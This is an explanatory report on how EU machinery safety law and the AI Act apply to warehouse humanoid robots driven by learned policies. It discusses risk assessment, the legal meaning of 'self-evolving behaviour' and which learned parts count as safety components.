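# How machinery law is adapting to robots whose behaviour is learned

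## How machine safety law works, and what a learned robot changes

Machinery safety law requires manufacturers and employers to protect people from the moving parts, loads and energy of machines. The EU's main definition of machinery covers any assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part, joined for a specific application, so lawnmowers, presses and robots all come under one act. Legislators wrote these rules for machines whose designers fix every movement in advance. Factories and warehouses are now adopting robots that learn their movements from data, and some manufacturers continue to train them after the sale.

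The central text in Europe is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Its Annex III legally requires manufacturers to follow the method that safety engineers have long used. Manufacturers outside Europe follow much the same steps through the international standard ISO 12100.

### The classic method

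The work begins with the limits of the machine. The manufacturer sets out the intended use (use in line with the instructions) and any reasonably foreseeable misuse (other use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour). For a robot arm that stacks boxes inside a fence, the limits include the weight of the boxes, the reach of the arm and the speed of the conveyor. The foreseeable misuse includes a worker climbing in to free a jammed box while the arm still has power.

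The manufacturer then lists the hazards, which are potential sources of injury, and the situations in which a person could be exposed to them. For example, the arm could crush someone against the pallet, or a box could fall from the gripper. The manufacturer also estimates each risk, which combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The Regulation prescribes no formula for combining the two.

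One common technique, failure modes and effects analysis, uses scores. Dassa (2026), in *Standards and Safety*, describes its use on a helium-cooled module at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The engineers scored each failure from 1 to 4 on three scales and multiplied the results:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The engineers had to act if the product of the scores rose above 8 or if any single score reached 4. A full rupture of an inner bellows scored 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The product was below the threshold, but the severity score was 4, so the engineers sized a safety device for this event and reduced the severity to 2. Dassa concedes that such scores are always partly subjective.

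Once the manufacturer has decided which risks are too high, the law sets the order of the remedies. The manufacturer must first use design to remove the hazard or reduce it, for example with a lighter arm or a lower speed. Where a risk remains, it adds protective measures, such as a fence with a gate that stops the arm when opened. It may use warnings, training and protective equipment only for the risks that are still left. A warning label cannot replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted. The manufacturer then repeats the cycle, since a new guard can create new hazards.

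### Safety functions and proof of conformity

The gate that stops the arm performs a safety function, meaning one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could raise a risk. The program that steers the arm to the next box is ordinary control. Engineers keep the two separate because they build safety functions to a much higher standard of reliability, often graded by performance level (PL) from a to e.

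A safety function usually works by bringing the machine to a safe state, the condition that ends the danger. The Regulation's definitions do not include this term. The fenced arm is in a safe state when its power is off and its brakes hold, but a legged robot that loses power may fall over, possibly onto somebody. The Robot Report described an earlier version of Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, that addresses this with a "Category 1" stop, which keeps power on the motors while the robot slows down and then shuts it off. Agility rates the robot's safety controller at PL d.

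After reducing the risks, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The requirements are broad, and harmonised standards supply the detail. These are European standards written at the request of the European Commission. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) counted 1,112 standards on the machinery list, some on principles common to all machines, others on safety devices or on one type of machine. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses them does not have to prove separately that the machine meets each requirement they cover.

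For humanoids, that shortcut is largely missing. *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), Le Fil Robotique's guide for the French trade press, reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged mobile robots and found that none had yet been published.

At the end the manufacturer affixes the CE marking, which is its own declaration that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it. People often mistake the marking for an official approval. For certain categories of machine, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products.

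### Three ways to control machine safety

The EU regulates machinery mainly before it is sold. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical file and is responsible for the result. Some products also involve a notified body, under procedures that depend on the category of machine. A machine that complies may then circulate in every member state, though market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous one off the market. A separate 2009 directive sets employers' duties for the work equipment they have.

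China relies on state-led standards. Public authorities decide which standards the country needs and steer the committees that draft them, with companies and research institutes taking part. Every product covered by a mandatory national standard must meet it. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a law, tender or contract makes them binding. The industry ministry has its own standardization committee, MIIT/TC08, for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body).

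The United States has no general check on industrial machines before sale. The main duty falls on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognized serious hazards under the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Industry writes the technical rules as voluntary standards. The national standard for industrial robots is R15.06, and its 2025 revision is based on the international standard ISO 10218. Much of the remaining pressure on makers to build safe machines comes from liability, because an injured person can sue them over a defective design.

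### How a learned policy is trained and run

A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Large ones, trained on broad data for many tasks, go by the name of robot foundation models, and the usual kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with Aₜ = [aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

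Here oₜ is the input at time t, consisting of camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints. Aₜ is a "chunk" of the next h actions. The policy π gives a probability distribution over chunks, so the same input can produce different movements.

Training starts from a model that has learned from images and text on the web. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, mostly ones that a person is steering by remote control. For the π₀ model, they used about 10,000 hours of such data. A last stage adapts the model to one robot or task, either with more demonstrations or with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error against a score. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An inspector cannot read these parameters to find out what a robot arm will do when a person's hand enters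 its workspace, as they could with the code of a conventional program.

The model computes actions more slowly than the motors need them, so the robot carries out one chunk of actions while the computer works out the next. One widely used technique fixes the actions that will run during that computation. The delay is short (π₀ takes about 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card), but if a person steps forward during it, the robot will not adjust its movement unless another system intervenes.

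Humanoids often have another learned layer, a whole-body controller that keeps the robot balanced while its arms and legs move. The VLA model gives this controller its goals. NVIDIA, which supplies the simulation software, says Agility trains Digit's controller through millions of parallel simulated trials, then runs the same policy in a second simulator to find faults that the first did not reveal.

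A test result for such a model may not hold when conditions change slightly. Kadam and Parsa review two sets of experiments. In one, π₀ and another model, OpenVLA, fell from above 90% success on a standard set of simulated tasks to 0% when the experimenters moved the objects slightly. In the other, a changed camera view or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. These experiments measured whether the robot finished a task in simulation, and a failed task does not necessarily injure anyone. Newer models also hold up somewhat better. The figures still matter for risk assessment, which begins by setting limits within which the machine behaves predictably, because small changes that an engineer would have placed well inside those limits disrupted the behaviour.

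### Frozen, retrained and continually learning models

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had when the machine was sold, but its output still depends on what the cameras pick up and on the instructions it receives. The behaviour of the robot as a whole can also change while the model's parameters stay fixed. Kadam and Parsa describe a humanoid system, HAF, in which reinforcement learning improves the robot's movements by adjusting only the random noise fed into a VLA model.

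Many makers will prefer to retrain the model centrally and send out the new version as an update. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes doing this with up to 96 robots. Operators marked each run as a success or a failure. For each failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched the successful runs for similar moments and trained the shared policy more heavily on what the robots had done there. Success at packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. During learning, robots on the same job could be running different versions of the policy. That is hard to reconcile with a law that assesses a model of machine and treats every unit as a copy.

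The time between versions can be short. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a shared policy from the experience of 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, typically after a few hours of real-world operation. Both projects used task success as the training signal. Neither objective has a separate term for how fast an arm passes a bystander, so a higher success rate does not show that an update is as safe as the previous version.

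Continual learning changes either the model's parameters or its stored experience while the machine is in use. The Commission's impact assessment mentions a modest case, a warehouse robot that follows a worker and memorises routes and obstacles as it carries loads. If two of these robots are identical on delivery, they will differ after a month in different buildings, and the manufacturer may never have examined either one after it changed.

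### The example robot

To compare the legal systems on the same facts, it helps to have one machine in view. The example robot is invented. It is a legged humanoid that moves boxes in a warehouse where people also work, and it has these parts:

- A VLA policy chooses its movements.
- A learned camera system detects people and slows the robot when someone comes near.
- A conventional safety-rated controller, with no learned parts, can cut power to the motors.
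- Every three months the maker sends out retrained weights, another word for the model's parameters.

Agility Robotics' humanoids in the field work behind physical barriers where their motion and stability pose risks, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Its new model, the Digit 5, is meant to work without these barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Another maker, Apptronik, and the logistics company GXO plan to bring up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, as reported in Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

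The learned camera system departs furthest from older safety engineering. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake never engages. This can happen even when all the hardware works. Engineers have failure rates for relays and valves, but they have to use tests to estimate how often a detector will miss a crouching worker in poor light, and the quality of that estimate depends on which scenes the tests include.

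### The assumption under strain

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment identified four concerns about how the old Machinery Directive dealt with new technology, and the example robot raises all of them. First, the robot shares space with people. The Directive's rules on moving parts relied on preventing contact or on guards, and some authorities doubted that this was enough. Second, the robot is connected, so a frozen camera image or an intruder on the network could make it move wrongly. Third, it receives software after the sale, and some authorities wanted to require a new CE marking for any safety-relevant update that the original risk assessment did not cover. Fourth, it uses machine learning. The Commission questioned whether a manufacturer can complete a risk assessment before sale, since a machine that adapts in use may go beyond what its designer considered. The Commission also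 noted that the Directive assumed a driver or operator and had no requirements for autonomous machines.

There was little evidence behind these concerns. Nobody tracked accidents with industrial robots at EU level, and most of those consulted thought the Directive was adequate for new technology to a moderate or large extent. The worry about machine learning came from reasoning about how such machines work, and later research on fleets of robots has made that reasoning more concrete. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, similarly find current robot rules ill-suited to systems with high autonomy and continuous learning.

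The new European Union Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour". It does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers dispute whether the phrase covers frozen models. The maker of the example robot can foresee in January that new weights will go out in April. But until the training is finished, the maker cannot know what those weights will make the robot do when a box slips and a worker reaches for it. Assessment before sale protects that worker only if the robot's behaviour in use is the behaviour the manufacturer assessed.

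## Does "self-evolving behaviour" include a model frozen before sale?

Suppose the maker of the example robot freezes its people-detecting camera system before sale and never retrains it. The meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" determines whether the strictest rules of the EU Machinery Regulation apply to that system. Recital 14 sets the aim of defining the Regulation's concepts as precisely as possible. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles, which courts use to interpret the law but which are not themselves binding. In the text that the European Union consolidated in May 2026, neither the 38 definitions in Article 3 nor the nine further definitions in Annex III cover "self-evolving behaviour".

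### Two versions of the phrase

Annex I lists the products that must go through special assessment procedures. Part A, the stricter part, includes safety components and built-in systems that perform safety functions and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body must check a product under this entry if its behaviour is at least partly self-evolving, it uses machine learning, and it ensures a safety function.

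Annex III, which contains the design requirements, refers instead to "self-evolving behaviour or logic" in machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", without mentioning machine learning or safety functions. This wording determines what the risk assessment must cover, how the machine should communicate with people and how its control system must work. For instance, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

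For the example robot, Annex I can apply only to the camera system, because the policy that moves boxes does not perform a safety function. Annex III could apply to both the camera system and the policy. If "self-evolving behaviour" excludes frozen models, the rule about task and movement space does not apply to a frozen VLA policy. The general rules for control systems would still apply, including the rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

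The Annex III passage on risk assessment imposes a duty on manufacturers but does not define AI, although IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, presents it as the Regulation's definition. The other half of the phrase, "varying levels of autonomy", is also unclear. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU AI Act defines it, and he expects ambiguity over machines with very little autonomy.

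### How the term replaced "AI system"

The Commission's 2021 proposal used "artificial intelligence system" where Annex I now has "self-evolving behaviour". EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023) shows that the proposal took its definition from the AI Act, which was still a draft. Where the AI Act's requirements applied to an AI system in a machine, machinery law would cover only the system's safe integration into the machine.

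The proposed list of high-risk products was much wider than the final one. It covered all software that ensures safety functions, with or without AI, and machinery with embedded AI systems that ensure those functions. A draft recital, reprinted in Parltrack's *71 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2021/0105(COD)*, gave safety software "based on artificial intelligence" as an example of a product that should count as high-risk.

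In early 2022, the French Presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, redrafted a recital on new kinds of machinery. The Council's working paper, *Machinery Regulation* (2022), shows that a reference to advanced machinery in general replaced the earlier description of collaborative robots that could learn new actions. The final recital 12 keeps the wider description.

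Members of the European Parliament meanwhile separated the machinery file from the AI Act so that the machinery rules could enter into force sooner, according to a press text republished by IEU Monitoring. This made it awkward for the Machinery Regulation to borrow a definition from the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Parliament's internal market committee voted on 3 May 2022. Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* quotes Ivan Štefanec, the member in charge of the file, as saying that the requirements now included "AI systems with self-determining and evolving behaviour".

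The Council's position of June 2022 made outside checks compulsory for certain self-evolving systems. CECE, an association of construction equipment makers, welcomed it. In a comment published by Lectura Press, the association said the new Annex I was close to the status quo and that self-evolving behaviour was the only area where compulsory outside checks were new. Parliament and the Council reached political agreement in December 2022. Agence Europe's *Machinery and equipment European Parliament and EU Council agree on strengthening rules* reported that six categories of machines would need a compulsory outside check, including those with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

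None of the 86 recitals in the final text explains why the legislators dropped the term "AI system". Mahler suggests they wanted to cover AI as it changes without being limited by a fixed definition, particularly since the Machinery Regulation came before the AI Act. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether they meant to change which products the list covered or only how it described them.

Two recitals explain the new entry, and supporters of both readings can use them. In recital 54, the European Union gave its reasons for listing self-evolving safety systems: "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". Recital 55 limits the entry by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

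### The narrow reading

A formula helps to separate the readings. A learned component computes

yₜ = f(xₜ, mₜ; θₜ)

Here yₜ is the output at time t, xₜ is the sensor input, mₜ is any stored experience and θₜ is the model's parameters. In a frozen detector without memory, only the input changes after the sale. On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if mₜ or θₜ keeps changing after the sale. On the broad reading, behaviour is self-evolving if training produced θₜ.

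The narrow reading starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. "Evolving" describes something still going on, and "self" suggests that the machine brings it about. Engineers finish training a frozen detector before they ship it. Intertek (2025), a testing company that favours the broad reading, argues that such a model's behaviour did evolve during training and that the results appear in operation. This fairly describes the model's history, but "trained" or "learned" would have been more natural if history was what mattered.

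The context in Annex III also points to change after the sale, since the duty to assess an "intended evolution" of behaviour concerns hazards during the machine's lifecycle. The Regulation defines the related term "lifetime" as starting when the product goes on the market or enters service, and by then a frozen model's training has ended. A supporter of the broad reading can answer that the duty covers evolution where it occurs and does not imply that every self-evolving system evolves after sale. That is logically possible, but the duty would then have nothing to apply to in a frozen model.

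Another argument rests on the Regulation's references to a "learning phase". The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then make dangerous changes to settings or rules, even while the machine is learning. Recital 12 also describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions" while working on defined tasks. These passages show that the legislators had learning in use in mind, but not that they were thinking only of that. The rule on the learning phase applies to every control system and does not contain the term "self-evolving", so it is weak evidence of what the term means.

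Recital 55 is the best support for the narrow reading, since a frozen detector is "incapable of learning" once the maker has sold it. However, the recital joins two descriptions with "and", and the second fits a trained detector badly because nobody programmed its rules for telling a person from a stack of boxes. The detector therefore falls between the systems the recital includes and the software it excludes. The drafting history also suggests a more limited purpose for the exclusion. The 2021 list had covered all safety software, and the recital may have been added only to exempt conventional software.

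If "self-evolving" meant "trained", the words "using machine learning approaches" in Annex I would add nothing, which supports the narrow reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. But the broad reading can give those words a function if "self-evolving" covers every kind of adaptation, including that of conventional controllers that adjust themselves. The words would then keep those controllers off the list. Legislators also sometimes repeat themselves, so the redundancy argument is not conclusive.

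### The broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading rely mainly on the purpose of the entry. Two of the four characteristics in recital 54, data dependency and opacity, apply equally to a frozen model. A detector trained on too few images of crouching workers will miss them whether or not it goes on learning, and freezing it does not make its parameters easier to interpret. The recital also does not mention change after sale, which is surprising if that was the main concern. Supporters of the narrow reading reply that the recital explains why self-evolving systems are on the list, not which systems qualify. The other two characteristics, connectivity and autonomy, are also common in machines that nobody proposes to add to Part A.

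The criteria for Part A support a similar argument. Under Article 6(7), a category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent potential risk and meets at least one further condition. One is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. Engineers do not have settled failure rates for learned detectors, even frozen ones. Another is a lack of harmonised standards. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record that a representative of the European standards bodies was not aware of any machinery committee working specifically on AI.

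These conditions fit frozen detectors well, but they are instructions to the Commission for changing the list and do not allow an authority to extend an existing entry to a product outside its wording. If the Commission concludes that frozen models present a serious risk and meet one of the conditions, it can add them by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, after consulting stakeholders. That power slightly weakens the case for reading the current entry broadly enough to cover them.

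Intertek proposes a test based on capability. It argues that a fixed neural network for detecting anomalies has "evolved" behaviour because it can respond to patterns it has not encountered before. The test is hard to apply because every detector's output depends on its input, including that of a simple light beam that stops a press when a hand breaks it. The neural network differs from the light beam in that data shaped its response, so the distinction still depends on training. Intertek sells testing and assurance for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. It does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

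Mahler's article is the main academic commentary on the term, but it does not settle whether the term includes frozen models. He treats "self-evolving" as close to "self-learning", and his main illustration is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles through reinforcement learning as it moves around. He worries that self-learned behaviour may go beyond what the manufacturer assessed. All of this suggests learning in use. But his example of a safety system covered by the Annex I entry is an emergency stop device that uses machine learning, and he does not require that it continue to learn. He also observes that the AI Act applies to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that this definition includes frozen models, which shows that wording was available to cover them explicitly.

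Both readings can produce odd results. On the broad reading, a decision tree with five readable rules would need an outside check if software had derived the rules from data, but a handwritten program too long for anyone to follow would not. On the narrow reading, a maker could avoid the check by freezing a detector, even if nobody could estimate its error rate well. Freezing does remove the danger that the detector will later change into something nobody has assessed.

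For a detector that never changes, the wording favours the narrow reading, but the broad reading better explains why the legislators were worried about these systems. The Court of Justice considers wording, context and purpose together, so a manufacturer cannot be certain which reading the court would adopt.

### Four test cases

The results below assume that each detector performs a safety function and that the machine has enough autonomy for Annex III to apply.

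| Case | Annex I, narrow | Annex I, broad | Annex III, narrow | Annex III, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same detector, retrained every quarter | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Robot that adapts through stored memory, with fixed weights | Only if the memory affects a safety function | If any trained part performs a safety function | Yes | Yes |
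| Self-tuning controller without machine learning | No | No | Yes | Depends on the version |

The two readings conflict directly over a person detector whose model is frozen before sale. Even on the narrow reading, the detector must still meet machinery law's general design requirements, and Part B of Annex I separately lists protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

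The example robot's quarterly updates may include new weights for the detector in its camera system. If they do, the detector is self-evolving under the version of the narrow reading that only requires behaviour to change after the sale. It is not self-evolving under the stricter version, which requires the machine to change itself, because the maker's engineers retrain the model and send out the result. Recital 32 gives some support to the stricter version, since it deals with foreseen software updates in one sentence and the intended evolution of behaviour in the next. But a maker that retrains the model on recordings from its own robots, perhaps with little human involvement, comes close to a system that changes itself. The word "partially" could cover this, though the Regulation does not explain the term. On either version, under recital 32, the risk assessment should cover updates that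 the maker already plans at the time of sale.

When a robot adapts through stored memory, its weights θ stay fixed while its memory m changes. Both versions of the Regulation's phrase refer to behaviour, not parameters, so a maker cannot avoid the term simply by showing that the weights are the same. If the robot uses stored records of where people usually stand to determine how early to slow down, the memory affects a safety function. Even the narrow reading then brings the robot under Annex I, provided that retrieving and using those records counts as machine learning. If the robot stores only the quickest route to a shelf, the memory matters only for Annex III.

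**A self-tuning controller.** Consider a conventional controller that lifts boxes of unknown weight. It can correct its estimate of the load, ŵ, at every step:

ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + γeₜ

Here, eₜ is how far the box is below its intended height, and γ is a fixed number chosen by the designer. The controller is not trained, so Annex I does not apply on either reading. Annex III does not require machine learning, and the controller's behaviour changes in use, so the narrow reading could include it. A broad reading that makes training the only test would exclude it. To include it, supporters of the broad reading would have to cover both frozen models and systems that change themselves.

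The formula also raises a problem for the narrow reading. It works like the integral term in ordinary industrial controllers, which corrects a movement according to its accumulated error. If every changing internal value counted as evolution, Annex III's special duties could extend to equipment that engineers have used safely for decades. The autonomy condition probably excludes most of this equipment, but the Regulation does not specify how much autonomy is required.

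### The Commission's unfinished guide

Manufacturers usually consult the Commission's guide when machinery law is unclear. Work on a new edition for the Regulation began with a preparatory meeting on 28 January 2025, and the plan was to finish it by the date the Regulation applies, preferably earlier. One of the five subgroups working on it deals with AI-powered safety functions and software as a safety component.

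Progress on this question has been slow. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held on 27 April, record concern that existing standards only partly cover the new cybersecurity and AI requirements while guidance is still pending. The group agreed to keep the guide focused mainly on these two subjects and planned to approve it chapter by chapter, so that finished parts could be published early.

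IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four draft chapters of the application guide appeared on 19 October and that the expert group endorsed them on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption and parts of the rules on control systems, seats and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. The chapter on control systems covers the log of software versions and outside influences such as cyberattacks, but not the paragraph on self-evolving behaviour. The editorial group reported in October that its members had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. IBF's update of 11 November listed no further chapters, and the complete guide was still due before the end of the year.

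Even a finished chapter would not settle the dispute. The Commission told the expert group in 2025 that the guide would offer examples and good practice, and that binding interpretation was a matter for the Court of Justice. At the April 2026 meeting, for example, the Commission said it had meant its original proposal to make seat belts mandatory, but member states warned that courts would follow the legal text regardless of the guide's interpretation, and that only an amendment would remove the ambiguity.

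A manufacturer that wants to sell a frozen detector in January 2027 may therefore have to decide without official advice whether the law requires an outside check. Arranging an unnecessary check would waste time and money. Skipping a required one is the greater risk, because the manufacturer would have put the product on the market without completing the proper conformity assessment, and authorities could act against every unit it had sold.

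## Which learned parts count as safety components

The Machinery Regulation's special checks for self-evolving systems apply only where a part performs a safety function, so the maker of the example robot has to know which of the robot's parts do. This is complicated because two EU acts define "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation, the term determines which protective parts are products in their own right. In the EU AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, it helps to determine which AI systems are "high-risk", the class with the strictest duties. Robot makers need both definitions because new machinery requirements for AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act must apply by August 2028.

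### The definition in machinery law

In Article 3(3) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union set five conditions, and a safety component must meet all of them:

- It is a physical or digital part of a product that the Regulation covers. Software counts.
- Its maker designed it, or intends it, to fulfil a safety function.
- A company places it on the market independently, and not only inside a machine.
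- Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
- The machine can work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

The light beam that stops a press when a hand interrupts it meets all five conditions if a sensor company sells it separately. The press would still work without the beam, but the operator would be in more danger.

The condition about safety functions excludes parts that are dangerous but don't protect anyone. The guard on a circular saw has a safety function. The blade can cut off a finger, but it has no safety function because its purpose is to cut wood.

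The last condition separates protective parts from working parts, but a part that is both can qualify if the machine would also run with an ordinary part in its place. For example, a hydraulic machine needs valves to run, but ordinary ones would do. Valves that can detect their own failures and that control dangerous movements can therefore qualify, and Annex II, the Regulation's list of safety components, includes them.

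The condition that a safety component be sold independently mostly determines who is responsible for the part. If a sensor company sells a person-detecting camera to robot makers, the camera is a safety component, and the sensor company must assess it and affix the CE marking. If a robot maker develops the same camera system and sells it only inside its robots, the system is not a safety component. The robot maker must instead cover it when assessing the robot, which has to meet the design requirements of Annex III in either case.

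### Embedded systems and the list in Annex II

Part A of Annex I divides self-evolving safety systems between two entries. Entry 5 covers safety components, which companies sell separately. Entry 6 covers machines whose embedded systems have not been placed on the market independently, but "in respect only of those systems". According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), under entry 6 a notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. The Commission's expert group endorsed this position in November 2025. If the example robot falls under entry 6 because of its learned camera system, the notified body will examine that system and not the policy that moves the boxes.

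A built-in learned system that performs a safety function can fall under entry 6 even if the robot could not walk without it. Entry 6 does not use the term "safety component", so it does not require that the machine can work without the system.

Annex II lists 20 safety components, including emergency stop devices, logic units (controllers that process safety signals) and devices that detect people. Entry 18 is "software ensuring safety functions", and entry 19 repeats the wording of Annex I for learned, self-evolving components. The list is indicative, so a part missing from it can still be a safety component if it meets the definition. The Commission can add or remove entries by delegated act.

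Entry 18 does not mention machine learning, so a person detector that a company freezes and sells as separate software is a safety component whether or not "self-evolving behaviour" includes frozen models. The dispute over that phrase affects only which checks the detector must go through.

### The definition in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition is wider because it contains two tests, and a component needs to pass only one of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it passes either of these tests:

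- **Purpose test:** its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- **Failure test:** its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

Neither test depends on whether a company sells the component separately or whether the machine can work without it. Both tests include property, while the machinery definition mentions only the safety of persons.

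The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the tests. For the purpose test, authorities look at what the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) writes in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The failure test depends on how the system behaves and what happens when it goes wrong, so the provider has less control over the result. The draft also describes the AI Act's definition as autonomous, so authorities should ignore the machinery definition when they classify an AI system under the Act.

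The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), so it interprets the definition as it stood before the July amendment. The wording of the failure test has not changed since then, so the Commission's examples for that test are still useful. Like the Commission's guide to machinery law, the draft is not binding (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

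### Why the legislators narrowed it

According to Recital 7 of the AI omnibus, the legislators made the amendment because they thought the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified. They warned of "a disproportionate scope" in the compromise text of May 2026, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the old definition, a company whose AI only saves electricity could have had the duties meant for systems that protect people.

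The new sentence on safety functions changed less than this reasoning suggests. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission had already interpreted the old definition as depending on whether the provider intended the function to prevent or mitigate risk, and the amendment made that interpretation binding.

The legislators also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which, Article 6(1a) and (1b), are hard to reconcile. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of certain functions, including user assistance, automation, convenience and performance optimisation. Under Article 6(1b), an AI system is a safety component "notwithstanding" this exclusion if its failure would endanger health and safety.

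Article 6(1a) does not exclude a whole warehouse robot, even though almost everything the robot does is automation, because Article 6(1b) takes precedence wherever a failure would endanger people. The exclusion applies to software such as a program that chooses the order in which the robot collects boxes, if a mistake would only slow the work. That program would have failed both tests anyway. Article 6(1a) may matter only for damage to property, which the main definition includes but Article 6(1b) does not mention. An automation system's status is uncertain if a fault could crush goods but not hurt anyone.

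Recital 7 describes the exclusion more broadly than the article does. It applies the words "non-safety related" only to quality control, so systems solely for automation or user assistance appear to be excluded altogether. This gives a provider only a weak argument for exclusion, because the passage explains what a safety function is without discussing the failure test, and a recital cannot override the wording of an article.

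### The example robot, part by part

If the maker of the example robot develops every part itself and sells only complete robots, none of the parts is a safety component under machinery law. The table therefore also shows what would happen if a supplier sold each part separately. The table includes a learned balance controller, which many humanoids have.

| Part | Safety function in machinery law | Safety component in machinery law, if sold separately | AI Act purpose test | AI Act failure test |
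|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA policy | No | No | Fails | Probably passes |
| Learned person detector | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Stop controller | Yes | Yes | Not an AI system | Not an AI system |
| Learned balance controller | If a safe stop depends on it | Unclear | If a safe stop depends on it | Passes |

The VLA policy is not a safety component in machinery law, even though it can swing a heavy box into somebody's head. Its purpose is to move boxes, and the robot cannot work without it. If the maker also trains the policy to keep the robot's arms away from people, it arguably has a safety function. But the robot still needs the policy to work, so the last condition of the definition excludes it unless a normal component could take its place. An authority might answer that an ordinary policy, without the extra training, could also move boxes and so would be that normal component. The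 Regulation does not define "normal component" for neural networks. Either way, the robot as a whole must meet the requirements of Annex III, including those for control systems.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the policy probably is a safety component. It fails the purpose test, because the provider intends it to automate work, but it probably passes the failure test, because a wrong movement can injure a worker.

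Under the Commission's draft guidelines, failures include incorrect outputs, drift, timing errors and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. This leaves the maker little room to argue that a policy that hits someone is doing what its training led it to do and so has not malfunctioned.

A better objection is that the person detector and the stop controller would intervene before the policy could hurt anyone. Under the draft guidelines, the danger has to arise in the context of the product and cannot be merely theoretical. For instance, AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if the appliance is designed in such a way that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A robot maker could argue that its design prevents a fault in the policy from hurting anyone. This argument would be convincing for a robot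 behind a fence, but it is less convincing for the example robot, which protects people using a second learned system that can miss them and a stop that may make the robot fall.

A policy that passes the failure test is high-risk only if EU law also requires a third-party assessment of the product that contains it. The example robot may need this assessment only because of its person detector, in which case the notified body would examine only the detector. The draft guidelines classify AI safety components of machines listed in Annex I as high-risk, but they do not address parts that the notified body never examines. It is therefore unclear whether the policy would be high-risk.

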